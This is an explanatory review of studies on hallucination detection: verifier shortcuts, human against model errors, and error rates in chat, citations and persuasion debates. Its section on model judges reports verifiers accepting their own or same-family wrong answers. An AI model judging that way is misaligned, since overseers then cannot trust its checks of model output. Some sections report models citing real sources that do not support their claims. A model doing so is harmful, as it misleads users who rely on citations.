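Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues grouped the replies by how much text each copied from the source. Unsupported replies that copied a lot scored higher on average than supported replies that paraphrased, on the word-overlap and meaning-based metrics and on Q². The classifiers also often accepted unsupported replies that shared many words with the source.

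A reply can reuse names from its source and still be wrong. In one example, the source lists Ringo Starr and George Carlin as narrators of *Thomas the Tank Engine* and separately gives the number of *Pokémon* episodes. DoHA's reply was that Starr created *Pokémon* and Carlin directed it, which the source doesn't support.

The meaning-based metrics and Q² did worse with longer sources. On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, which have much longer sources than Wizard of Wikipedia, they gave supported and unsupported replies nearly identical scores.

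The best classifier had a macro F1 of only about 46%. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues trained it on 8,000 examples in which people wrote all the supported replies, while GPT2 wrote the generic replies and many of the unsupported ones. This training set partly repeats the problem in HaluEval. If the classifier learned to associate human style with support, that would not have helped it on BEGIN, where models wrote all the replies.

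### Scores that don't carry over

A verifier that has learned a shortcut should do worse on a dataset where the shortcut fails. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares several metrics with existing labels on BEGIN and HaluEval. The table shows weighted F1, which is the average of each label's F1, weighted by how common the label is. Random answers would score between 0.50 and 0.56.

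| Test set | FaithDial critic | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, CMU-DoG | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| BEGIN, TopicalChat | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| BEGIN, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.53 | 0.66 |

The critic did well on BEGIN but no better than chance on HaluEval, probably because of its training data, FaithCritic. Many of the unfaithful replies in FaithCritic contain opinions or personal stories, whereas HaluEval's false dialogue replies are supposed to change one name and keep the rest. The critic also learned only from human writing, so it had no opportunity to associate machine style with falsehood and couldn't use that style to identify HaluEval's false replies.

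The mix of labels can also make scores misleading. Kulkarni and colleagues found that two other metrics labelled every reply from CMU-DoG and TopicalChat as a hallucination. Most replies in those parts of BEGIN are hallucinated, so the two metrics agreed with the better ones on most replies without distinguishing hallucinated replies from the rest.

### Are model judges more lenient towards machine text?

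A verifier that has learned to associate machine style with falsehood marks too many true machine-written replies as false. Language models used as judges might instead accept too many false replies when the text resembles their own.

There is good evidence that models tend to accept their own mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), 12 models checked their own and one another's solutions to problems. They were more likely to accept a wrong solution if they or a model in the same family had written it. Among models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions when their own output resembled the solver's.

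Self-preference may be worse in more capable models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) looks at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the alternative was right. In these cases, models with higher overall accuracy tended to prefer their own answer more often. They make fewer mistakes, but seem more confident in the ones they make. Judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned for longer before giving a verdict.

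This leniency may come from shared beliefs rather than a liking for a familiar style. A model that believes a false answer will probably accept it from anyone. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tests models on questions about medical images, offers some support for this. Verifiers could prefer their own answers, right or wrong, but on average the preference was stronger for wrong ones. A preference for style alone should affect right and wrong answers about equally, unless verifiers already accept nearly all correct answers, which would leave little room to favour their own.

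Comparisons that include human writing give mixed results. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), model judges consistently rated human summaries as more faithful than model summaries, with smaller gaps in coherence and conciseness. Human raters also found the human summaries more faithful. Any leniency the model judges had towards model text was too weak to reverse the faithfulness ranking.

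*Beyond Belief* (2026) found that models separated credible news from archived misinformation better than true from false generated items. For the two models tested on both, the gap in credibility ratings between true and false items was larger on the archived material, by 1.80 points for one model and 1.48 for the other. This could mean that models are too trusting of generated falsehoods, but the paper notes that the two collections also differ in format, source and how easy the claims are to verify.

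False academic references show a similar pattern. In *HALLMARK* (2026), three model verifiers caught between 65.6% and 73.0% of 90 false references written by a model, a lower rate than for false references from any other source. The sources also differed in how the errors were made, so authorship may not explain the lower rate.

Yao and Sun (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had models check claims in news reports written by the same model or by other models. The models were better at confirming true claims than at rejecting false ones. They might be just as bad at rejecting false claims written by people, so this isn't evidence that they are more likely to accept a false claim when a machine wrote it.

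Other experiments found little or no effect. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether naming a statement's author changed how much models agreed with it. Attributing statements to a language model changed average agreement by less than 1% compared with naming no author. Mistral's agreement fell by 0.85%, while o3-mini's rose by 0.6%. The experiment did not test the effect of recognising an author's style.

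*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tests whether models resist corrections to their own drafts when a program has confirmed that the corrections are right. The four models tested showed little or no such resistance.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) comes closest to isolating style. A model rewrote human documents, and a model judge rated both versions for relevance to a search. The judge didn't rate the rewritten versions higher, even though both models came from the same family. This experiment measured relevance rather than truth, but researchers could test leniency on facts the same way, by having a model reword true and false human statements and comparing the judge's verdicts on each pair.

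## The same question answered wrongly by a person and by a model

When a model rewords a person's statement, the style changes but the facts stay the same. Researchers can also collect two wrong answers to the same question, one from a person and one from a model. Marín did this for 212 questions, and the resulting pairs are close to the matched pairs that DialFact lacks.

The questions cover nine subjects, including programming (65 questions), finance (40) and medicine (40). Marín took the right answers from authoritative sources and the wrong ones from the non-expert who answered from memory, a method psychologists call provoked confabulation. Each wrong answer had to be within 20% of the length of the right one, and the average lengths were 57.3 and 55.6 words.

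To get the model's errors, Marín prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write plausible false answers to the same questions. Another 500 pairs of right and wrong answers came from the question-answering part of HaluEval, where ChatGPT had written the false answers on request.

### Which answer is closer to the question

Marín compared the answers with sentence encoders, programs that turn a text into a list of several hundred numbers. Texts that use similar words about similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are, with 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. For each pair of answers, Marín checked whether

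cos(question, right answer) > cos(question, wrong answer).

Guessing would pick the right answer in 50% of pairs. The table shows how often each of four encoders did so, along with the average similarity between the right and wrong answers.

| Encoder | Right answer closer, person's errors (%) | Claude's errors (%) | HaluEval (%) | Similarity of right and wrong, person | Claude | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
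| MiniLM | 69.3 | 72.6 | 95.4 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| MPNet | 78.3 | 75.9 | 97.2 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| BGE | 71.7 | 73.1 | 96.6 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| GTE | 69.3 | 73.6 | 88.4 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The person's errors and Claude's were about equally hard to detect. The rates differ by at most 4.3 points, and with 212 questions each rate is uncertain by about 6 points either way.

The test ignores how much closer the right answer is than the wrong one. The average gap in similarity was only a little over half as large for Claude's errors as for the person's (0.027 against 0.044 with MiniLM, for example). In use, a verifier is normally given one reply, not a right and a wrong one to compare, so it would have to compare that reply's score with a fixed threshold. The smaller gap would probably make Claude's errors harder to catch.

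Marín also tried an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. It picked out the right answer in 57.5% of the pairs with the person's errors, barely better than guessing. Marín doesn't report this figure for Claude's errors, so the result can't show whether human errors are harder for entailment models to detect than a model's errors.

### Why HaluEval was easier

Marín thinks HaluEval is easy because its errors come from a model that was told to write false text. In Marín's view, the instruction leaves traces in the text, and a method that scores 95% is probably detecting those traces.

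The experiment counts against this explanation, because Claude's false answers were also prompted and were as hard to detect as the person's. Prompting may leave traces, but it can't produce HaluEval's high rates on its own.

Length and format could explain more. With MiniLM and MPNet, the right and wrong answers in HaluEval have a similarity of only about 0.1, which is low for two answers to the same question. Answers that differed by a single name should be much more alike. In Marín's example, the capital of Australia, "Sydney" and "Canberra" should be almost impossible to separate with an encoder.

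In HaluEval, the false answer can be about five words longer than the true one, which is a loose limit when the true answer is short. If the true answer is a two-word name, the false one can be a seven-word sentence. Marín matched the lengths of the person's answers but doesn't report lengths for the HaluEval pairs.

A result from TruthfulQA fits this explanation. TruthfulQA's false answers tend to be shorter than its true ones and were usually closer to the question, so the encoder test did worse than guessing. If HaluEval's true answers are the shorter ones, the same tendency for shorter answers to be closer to the question would make the test look excellent. This is still a hypothesis, but running the encoders on HaluEval pairs of equal length could test it, as could having Claude write false answers to HaluEval's questions.

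The age of the model is another possible cause, since HaluEval's errors come from the 2023 version of ChatGPT and Marín's from a model almost three years newer. The subjects of the questions may also matter.

### How the person went wrong

Marín describes three patterns in the non-expert's answers. In the first, the person uses the subject's vocabulary but gets the facts wrong. When asked about a Roth IRA, an American retirement account, the person invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory withdrawals from age 65. The answer still used terms such as "contributions" and "adjusted gross income", so an encoder had few cues for detecting the errors.

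In technical subjects, the person often gave an answer that was structured like a good one but had the wrong content. GROUP BY is a database command that gathers rows with the same value, for instance to add up sales by country. The person said that it splits a query into parts that run in parallel. As in a correct answer, the person named the command, gave a mechanism and said when to use it.

The CRISPR answer is an example of the remaining pattern. The person described protein repair instead of gene editing and used terms such as "chaperones" and "refolding" that made the answer less like the correct one.

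With wrong answers all written by the same person, the encoder test picked out the right answer in 56.9% of pairs in subjects with template-like answers and 87.8% in subjects whose answers explain how something works. This 31-point gap is about seven times the largest gap between the person and Claude. A test set's mix of subjects can therefore affect its difficulty far more than the choice of author did here.

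The subject of the questions might also account for part of HaluEval's advantage. The 87.8% is close to the lowest HaluEval rate, 88.4%, so a set made up mostly of factual questions could score highly whether a person or a model wrote the errors. But subject alone is unlikely to explain similarities as low as 0.1.

All of this is based on one person. Someone more willing to invent details, or less familiar with financial jargon, might have made errors that were easier to spot.

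### People imitating a model's mistakes

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues had people write errors on purpose for *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* Their dataset, SHEEP, contains 20,000 answers to questions about images, split equally among Chinese, English, French and Italian. People wrote 1,600 of the answers, and five vision-language models, which take images and text as input, produced the other 18,400. Many of the questions rest on a false premise, and some images show oddities such as a three-legged cat. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contradicts the image or adds something the image doesn't support.

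The researchers chose the answers in three ways:

- They drew half of the model answers at random, 460 per model in each language.
- For the other half, they had the model Gemma 3 label every output with a type of error, then used its labels to get a more even mix. Misread text and miscounted objects are rare in a random sample, so they took every answer that Gemma had put in those categories.
- For the human-written answers, members of the team wrote 100 in each language, each with one deliberate error. They translated these by machine into the other three languages and corrected the translations.

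The 1,600 human-written items are therefore 400 separate answers, each in four languages.

The writers were told to imitate a model, for example by opening with "excellent question!" or announcing that they would carefully analyse the image. They couldn't use a model to help. The error had to be visible in the image, and they aimed for equal numbers of inventions, misdescriptions, misreadings and miscounts.

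Their imitation was imperfect. A simple classifier that used only sequences of letters and words could usually tell which English answers were human-written, with an F1 of 0.88. Human answers were no easier to recognise than QwenVL's (0.88) and only slightly easier than Gemma's (0.86), but much easier than InternVL's (0.43).

Three annotators marked the errors in each answer. Their agreement (alpha) on whether an answer contained any error was 0.57 for human-written answers, 0.46 for preselected model answers and 0.41 for random model answers. As in DialFact, the higher agreement on human-written answers probably has more to do with the writers' instructions, which required each error to be discoverable and of a particular type, than with people having written them.

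### Judges and detectors on SHEEP

Mickus and colleagues had Gemma name the type of error in each answer, or say that there was none. They counted its label as correct if at least one annotator had chosen the same one. Gemma was right about 66.4% of the human-written answers, but only 45.9% to 57.4% of the answers from each of the five models. It was right about 54.3% of its own answers. Italian was the exception, where Gemma did slightly better on LLaVA's answers (67.6%) than on human-written ones (65.0%).

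Gemma did better on the human-written answers than on the model answers, even though the scoring rule should have favoured the model answers. Annotators disagreed more about those, so more labels counted as correct. A single planted error of a listed type is probably easier to classify than an error a model makes on its own.

A benchmark of easy errors can still be useful if better judges score higher on it. To test this, the researchers had ten models judge answers from every source in all four languages, which gave 40 F1 scores per source. They then calculated the correlation between the scores on different sources. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell in perfect proportion.

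Scores on human-written answers correlated with scores on answers from four of the models at between 0.77 and 0.92, and with scores on QwenVL's answers at 0.71. The researchers conclude that human-written data gives the highest correlations, but scores on answers from Gemma and MiniCPM both had a higher correlation with the QwenVL scores (0.77).

The judges also ranged from 2 billion to 38 billion parameters. If large judges outperformed small ones on every source, that alone would produce high correlations. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence that human-written answers could distinguish between judges of similar ability.

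The second detector, adapted from the HalluShift++ method, did badly on everything. It uses signals from inside a model, such as the model's confidence in each word, to decide which pieces of text are hallucinated. When it also had to name the type of error, its F1 was 0.20 on both random and human-written answers and 0.22 on preselected ones. We can conclude little from such low scores about whether the sources are equally difficult.

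In a simpler version of the task, the detector only had to separate hallucinated text from the rest. Its F1 was 0.28 on random answers and 0.40 on human-written ones. The difference comes almost entirely from the larger share of errors in the human-written answers. The detector's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that errors made up about 10% of the text in random answers and 17% in human-written ones. Flagging all the text would have given an F1 of about 0.18 on random answers and 0.29 on human-written ones, and the detector beat that by roughly 0.1 in both cases.

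### What 27 teams found

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition based on SHEEP. Twenty-seven teams built systems to mark the hallucinated parts of each answer. The training data contained only model answers, but people wrote a third of the test answers, so the competition tested whether systems that had learned from models' errors could find people's errors.

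These are some of the English results. The score measures how well a system's confidence that each character is hallucinated matches the annotators' marks.

| System | Human-written | Random model answers | Preselected model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| vroom-vroom | 0.684 | 0.440 | 0.474 |
| TÜRKSAT | 0.646 | 0.492 | 0.522 |
| L1cache (doesn't see the image) | 0.297 | 0.436 | 0.389 |
| Baseline that marks nothing | 0.013 | 0.296 | 0.162 |

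The baseline gets full marks on an answer without errors and zero on any other, so its score is the share of error-free answers. Only 1.3% of the human-written answers had no marked error, compared with 29.6% of the random ones. In the English training data, the figure was about 25%, based on the count in *SKstars at SHROOM* (Athar, Ahsan and Jung, 2026).

A system that marks very little can do reasonably well on random answers, where it gets credit for leaving error-free answers unmarked, but badly on human-written ones. L1cache seems worse at finding human errors, but up to 0.296 of its 0.436 score on random answers could come from this credit.

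The comparison is clearer for vroom-vroom. If it scored zero on every error-free random answer, its average on the random answers with errors would be 0.440 ÷ 0.704, or about 0.63. That is the maximum, since any points for error-free answers would lower it. Its average on human-written answers with errors was at least 0.68, so the human errors were easier for this system. For TÜRKSAT, the same calculation gives at most 0.70 on random answers with errors and at least 0.64 on human-written ones, so it doesn't show which were easier.

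*SpanCalib-VLM* (Abebe and Moslem, 2026) reports that its system's English score fell from 0.413 on validation data to 0.321 in the final test. Unfamiliar human writing can't be the main reason, because the system did worse on all three types of answer in the test. The organisers' breakdown gives it 0.325 on human-written answers, 0.344 on random ones and 0.297 on preselected ones.

Vázquez and colleagues also compared the team rankings that the three kinds of answer produced. The random answers are the best guide to what models normally do, so a good substitute for them should put the teams in a similar order. The rank correlation between human-written and random answers, where 1 means an identical order, ranged from 0.58 to 0.91, depending on the language and the scoring method.

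In English, preselected model answers were a better substitute than human-written ones, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 against 0.68 to 0.83. In the other languages, the two were about equally good. Human-written errors can therefore separate strong systems from weak ones, but they are less reliable for choosing between systems of similar quality. The competition as a whole has the same limitation. When the organisers resampled the English test answers, the leading team's rank varied between 1st and 10th.

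### Real mistakes in peer reviews

For *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected errors that people made without being asked to, in reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Two experts compared 1,161 reviews with the papers and found 20 hallucinations, defined here as claims that the paper contradicts or doesn't support. Lin and colleagues treat the reviews as human-written, though some reviewers may have had help from a model.

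Twenty errors are too few to train a detector, so the researchers made more. They took reviews from two conferences and had a model rewrite individual sentences to add a particular kind of error, such as a wrong number or an exaggerated claim. Another check removed rewrites that hadn't changed the meaning. They then trained Qwen3-32B on these synthetic errors and tested it on the real reviews, alongside models that had only been prompted.

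| Detector | Real errors found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on synthetic errors | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85.0% |

The trained detector found every real error, and its false alarm rate was 252 ÷ 1,141, or 22.1%. That may sound tolerable, but there were 57 reviews without an error for every one that had one. The detector raised 272 alarms, of which 20 were correct:

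20 ÷ (20 + 252) = 7.4%.

Someone who followed up its alarms would find nothing wrong about 13 times out of 14.

On synthetic NeurIPS reviews, 87% of the same detector's alarms were correct, compared with 7.4% on real reviews. About half of the synthetic reviews contained an error, and the detector's false alarm rate on them was about 13%. Some of the drop comes from a higher false alarm rate on real reviews, but most of it is because errors are rare in real reviews. If the detector had performed as well on the real reviews as on the synthetic ones, it would have found 17 of the 20 errors and raised about 145 false alarms, so only 10% of its alarms would have been correct. For half its alarms to be correct while it found all 20 errors, its false alarm rate would have to be below 1.8%.

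Lin and colleagues got a similar result in a separate check. They ran a trained detector on 13,803 real reviews, inspected 200 of the passages it flagged, and confirmed 11 (5.5%) as hallucinations. Some of the false alarms came from reviewers who had accurately repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper under review.

The perfect detection rate is also only a small improvement, since Qwen3-32B found 19 of the 20 errors without any training on synthetic examples. Training mainly removed 85 false alarms. With only 20 errors to find, catching all of them isn't clearly better than catching 17, as Claude did. Claude also raised only three false alarms, which would make it much more practical for anyone checking the results by hand. Lin and colleagues suggest using the trained detector to narrow down the reviews and leaving the final decision to a person or a stronger model.

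### Different ways for a person to be wrong

These studies don't show that human errors are generally easier or harder to detect than a model's. Gemma and at least one strong system in the competition detected SHEEP's human-written errors more easily than the model-written ones, but Marín's human-written errors were about as hard to detect as Claude's. The results probably differ because SHEEP's writers could see the right answer and planted one visible mistake, while Marín's non-expert didn't know the answer and had to invent one.

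The reviewers had the paper available and still misreported it. One wrote "phi-3" where the paper had used the model Phi-2, and another said that a method minimises a quantity it maximises. These slips resemble the small substitutions in synthetic test sets more than they resemble the CRISPR answer. That could be partly because the published examples come from passages flagged by a detector trained on such substitutions.

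The studies seem to disagree about whether results on artificial errors carry over to real ones. Marín found that high scores on HaluEval didn't carry over to a person's mistakes, whereas Lin and colleagues' detector learned from synthetic errors and found every real one in the peer reviews. But the detector failed there by raising false alarms, which Marín's test can't measure because every pair in it contains a wrong answer.

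None of the studies compares unintentional mistakes by a person and a model on the same question. Marín has a person's guesses but a model's deliberate falsehoods, while SHEEP has models' ordinary mistakes but people's deliberate falsehoods. A fairer test would ask models Marín's questions under ordinary instructions and keep their wrong answers. Current models would probably get many of the questions right, so the test would need harder questions or far more of them.

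None of them uses ordinary multi-turn conversation either. Marín's pairs and SHEEP's items each consist of one question and one answer, and a peer review is a long document about another long document. These tests leave out the references to earlier messages and the small talk that make dialogue harder to check. Error and detection rates in a chat could be quite different from those in these studies.

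## How often models err in conversation, and how people compare

Ren and colleagues measured how often models hallucinate in ordinary chat, using replies from an archive of a million conversations that people had with language models between April and August 2023. Human labellers found a hallucination in 251 of the 800 replies they read (31.4%). The replies came from 25 models available in 2023, so the figure does not describe current chatbots.

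The rate also describes a particular kind of chat. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two replies. They removed unsafe material and any conversation with a question shorter than 3 words or longer than 156, which left about 48,000. A program then grouped the conversations by subject, and the researchers dropped the groups that mostly asked for stories or code, because the correctness of such output is hard to judge objectively. From the remaining 25,600, they chose the 400 most typical of their groups, taking more from the larger groups. The rate for everything people asked in 2023 could be quite different.

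Errors tended to occur together in the same conversation. The 251 hallucinated replies came from 163 conversations, so both replies were wrong in 88 of them and only one was wrong in the other 75. If errors had fallen at random, both replies would have been wrong in only about 39 conversations. The model may have built its second answer on a wrong first one, or both questions may have been on a subject it handled badly. We can't tell which from the counts alone.

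The rate was highest for mathematics and for dates and calendars, at 60% each, followed by AI and machine learning at 42%. These figures are rough because the 24 subject groups average only about 33 replies each, and the standard error for a group of that size is around 10 percentage points.

### What counted as an error

Ren and colleagues sorted the hallucinations into three types. In 157 replies, the model contradicted known facts. For example, one user asked whether an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy it gained when lifted to that height. The model said no, though it gave the same formula for both. In 9 replies, the model contradicted itself. In one of these, it tried to solve a simple problem about the price of a bat and a ball, but its lines of algebra didn't follow from one another.

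The other 85 replies conflicted with the user's request. For example, when someone asked how to make amphetamines, the model described what amphetamines are. Such a reply can be entirely true. The closest label in Dziri and colleagues' 2022 audit of human conversations would have been "uncooperative", which they kept separate from hallucination.

Counting only the replies that contradicted known facts lowers the rate from 31.4% to 19.6%. The share of replies containing a false statement is probably slightly higher than 19.6%, because each reply was assigned only one type and an off-topic reply can also contain a factual error.

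Three people labelled the first 200 conversations, and the lead annotator settled their disagreements. Only one person labelled the other 200, so those labels are less certain.

### How well models spotted the errors

Ren and colleagues then asked six openly available models to find the hallucinated replies, without giving them worked examples. The last row of the table is calculated for a detector that flags every reply.

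| Detector | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 63.3 | 64.5 | 63.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.9 | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.9 | 49.8 | 51.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9 | 45.8 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0 | 27.9 | 38.5 |
| Flagging every reply | 31.4 | 100 | 47.8 |

Three of the six models barely beat flagging everything, and Mistral did worse than that. When the researchers scored the human labellers against one another in the same way, the average F1 was 73.8%, about 10 points above Qwen-3-32B, so the best of the models should not be judged against 100%.

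Letting several models vote didn't beat the best single model, which suggests that they tend to miss the same errors. Showing a detector the first question and answer before it judged the second lowered F1 for five of the six models. F1 for the sixth, Qwen-3-32B, rose slightly to 64.3%. Park and Zubiaga similarly found that leaving out the earlier messages helped their verifier on DialFact.

### Harder questions, with citations required

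The people in the 2023 archive asked whatever they liked, and many of their questions would be easy for a newer model. Fan and colleagues wanted questions that would still be hard for the models of late 2025. They based the research questions on papers published up to 2023, so that the models would probably have seen them in training. Half of those papers had over 1,000 citations and half had between 5 and 30. The medical questions came from published guidelines, and most of the legal ones came from an existing collection. The coding questions covered four programming languages and included requests such as naming five Scala libraries for a particular networking task.

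Each conversation had three turns, and every question included an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. In law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions per subject and checked up to five claims from each reply. In coding, they judged the whole reply because programmers seldom cite sources. They counted a reply as hallucinated if the model told the user to install a nonexistent package, imported one, or called a nonexistent function.

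These are the hallucination rates for some of the models, in per cent. The figures for law, research and medicine are shares of claims, and those for coding are shares of replies.

| Model | Law | Medicine | Research | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 71.0 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
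| Same, with web search | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 74.6 | 76.8 |

An 84% rate doesn't mean that 84% of what Opus 4.5 said about research was false. The judge extracted only claims with citations, and was told to fail a claim if any detail of the citation was wrong, such as the year, or if the source supported only part of the claim. A true statement that cited the wrong paper would therefore count as a hallucination.

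Larger and newer models did better. Among OpenAI's models with reasoning switched off, the average error rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, released that December. The best result in late 2025 was 30.2%, for Opus 4.5 with web search. The companies have since replaced these models, so that figure is likely too high for the best models a year later.

### Invented sources and real ones that don't support the claim

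A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist as described or because a real source doesn't support the claim. The second failure is harder for a reader to notice. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model gives a correct citation for the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but says that the set covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The questions were meant to have answers that don't change over time.

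Fan and colleagues report each kind of failure for the research questions as a percentage of all the claims checked. Every hallucinated claim fails on the reference, the content or both, so subtracting the reference failures from all hallucinated claims leaves those whose reference is correct but doesn't support them.

| Model | Faulty reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
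| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| Same, with web search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| Same, with web search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |

Web search removed most of the faulty references for both models. Among claims with a correct reference, the share that the reference didn't support also fell, from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5. As a share of all GPT-5.2's claims, however, those with a correct reference that didn't support them hardly changed, because search also gave the model many more correct references to misreport.

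Part of Opus's lead may come from the sources it cited. The models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and most research papers are PDFs. According to Fan and colleagues, Claude cited encyclopedia-style pages much more often, while GPT more often cited research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easier to read and report correctly. A user who wanted the original research might still prefer GPT's citations, but would need to check about half of them.

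Whether a source supports a claim is partly a matter of judgement. The two students who tested the automatic judge agreed with each other on this 92.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the judge's verdicts matched their consensus.

Search didn't help everywhere. GPT-5.2's error rate rose by 2.1 points in law, and Opus 4.5's rose by 3.3 points in coding, though both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

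### Later turns, more reasoning and obscure facts

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, since the same wrong citations often came back. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning later repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references (about 20%), while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

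Most models had so few repeats that copied citations are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. The model that wrote them was instructed to be specific and to build on what had already come up, and a specific question about a paper calls for details that a model is less likely to know. In coding, however, the rate fell in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the same narrowing, because fixing one function leaves less room for invention than building a whole program.

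Letting a model reason before it answers also had mixed effects. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models scored about the same on average.

In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real things and others about things the researchers had invented. For example, they asked for the dimensions of a real painting by a little-known artist, and which gallery represented a painting that doesn't exist. For artworks and research papers, which had both kinds of question, models were more likely to admit ignorance about the invented items and to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a model has seen traces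 of the obscure items in training, enough to make a guess worthwhile. If so, a test that used only invented names would make models look more careful than they are with real but little-known subjects.

### Errors per reply and errors per claim

The 31.4% for the 2023 chats and the 30.2% for Opus 4.5 with web search are not directly comparable. The first is the share of replies with at least one hallucination, while the second is mostly a share of individual claims.

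If each claim in a reply has the same chance *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that a reply with *n* claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each reply made five claims and 30% of claims were wrong, 83% of replies would contain an error. Conversely, if the 2023 replies made five claims each, an error in 31.4% of replies would mean that about 7% of claims were wrong. Five is a guess, but a plausible one for replies that averaged 134 tokens, or roughly 100 words.

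The later questions were much harder, and the later judge would fail a true claim for a faulty citation, so the results don't mean that models got four times worse between 2023 and 2025.

How errors are counted matters most when the replies differ in length. Suppose a person and a model answer the same question, and the person makes 5 claims, of which 20% are wrong on average, while the model makes 30, of which 10% are wrong. The model then makes 3 false claims on average and the person makes 1, even though a smaller share of the model's claims are wrong.

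| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5 | 30 |
| Wrong claims, on average | 1 | 3 |
| Right claims, on average | 4 | 27 |
| Error rate per claim | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of at least one error | 67% | 96% |

The model is twice as reliable as people per claim, but it makes three times as many errors per reply and almost never gives a reply without one. The last row assumes that errors occur independently. In practice they cluster, as they did in the 2023 chats, so the figures in that row would be lower. The average numbers of wrong claims don't depend on this assumption.

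A reader deciding whether to believe a particular sentence needs the error rate per claim. The number of errors per reply matters more to someone who plans to paste the whole answer into a report, because they have to find every error in it.

On the legal questions, Opus 4.5's hallucination rate per claim barely changed between low and high reasoning effort, going from 46.2% to 44.8%. But the model wrote more at high effort, and the number of claims sampled from 300 replies at each level rose from 1,184 to 1,454. This implies that the number of hallucinated claims in the sample rose from about 547 to 651. The true increase may be larger, because the researchers took at most five claims from each reply.

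### People and models arguing the same case

Comparing models with people requires the same questions and the same graders for both. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people and models try to change strangers' minds in text chats, and ran the same automatic fact-check on every message either side sent. A program picked out the checkable claims and then searched the web for evidence.

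The conversations in the first three of their four studies were about ten British policy questions and typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models included ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20 and two versions of Claude Opus. A computer randomly assigned each stranger to a person or a model without showing which.

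Whether models were more accurate than people in these debates depended on the model. Hackenburg and colleagues report that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were "far less" accurate.

The number of claims differed much more consistently. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. After the first study, 43 of the debaters got about eight hours of practice with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said. They then made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5.

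A model therefore made about eight times as many claims as a coached debater, so to state fewer falsehoods in a conversation, it would need an error rate per claim less than about an eighth of the debater's. A model could easily be more accurate per claim than the debaters and still tell its partner several more falsehoods, along with far more true things.

An earlier study that Hackenburg also worked on, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), applied a similar check to the claims of AI persuaders only and rated 81% of them accurate. At that rate, a conversation with 37 claims would contain about 7 inaccurate ones, which is more than the total number of claims a coached debater makes. This is an illustration, not an estimate for the newer models, because the two studies used different sets of models.

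The 81% is also generous, since the checker scored each claim from 0 to 100 and any score above 50 counted as accurate. The average score was 77. Fan and colleagues' judge would have failed a claim with only partial support.

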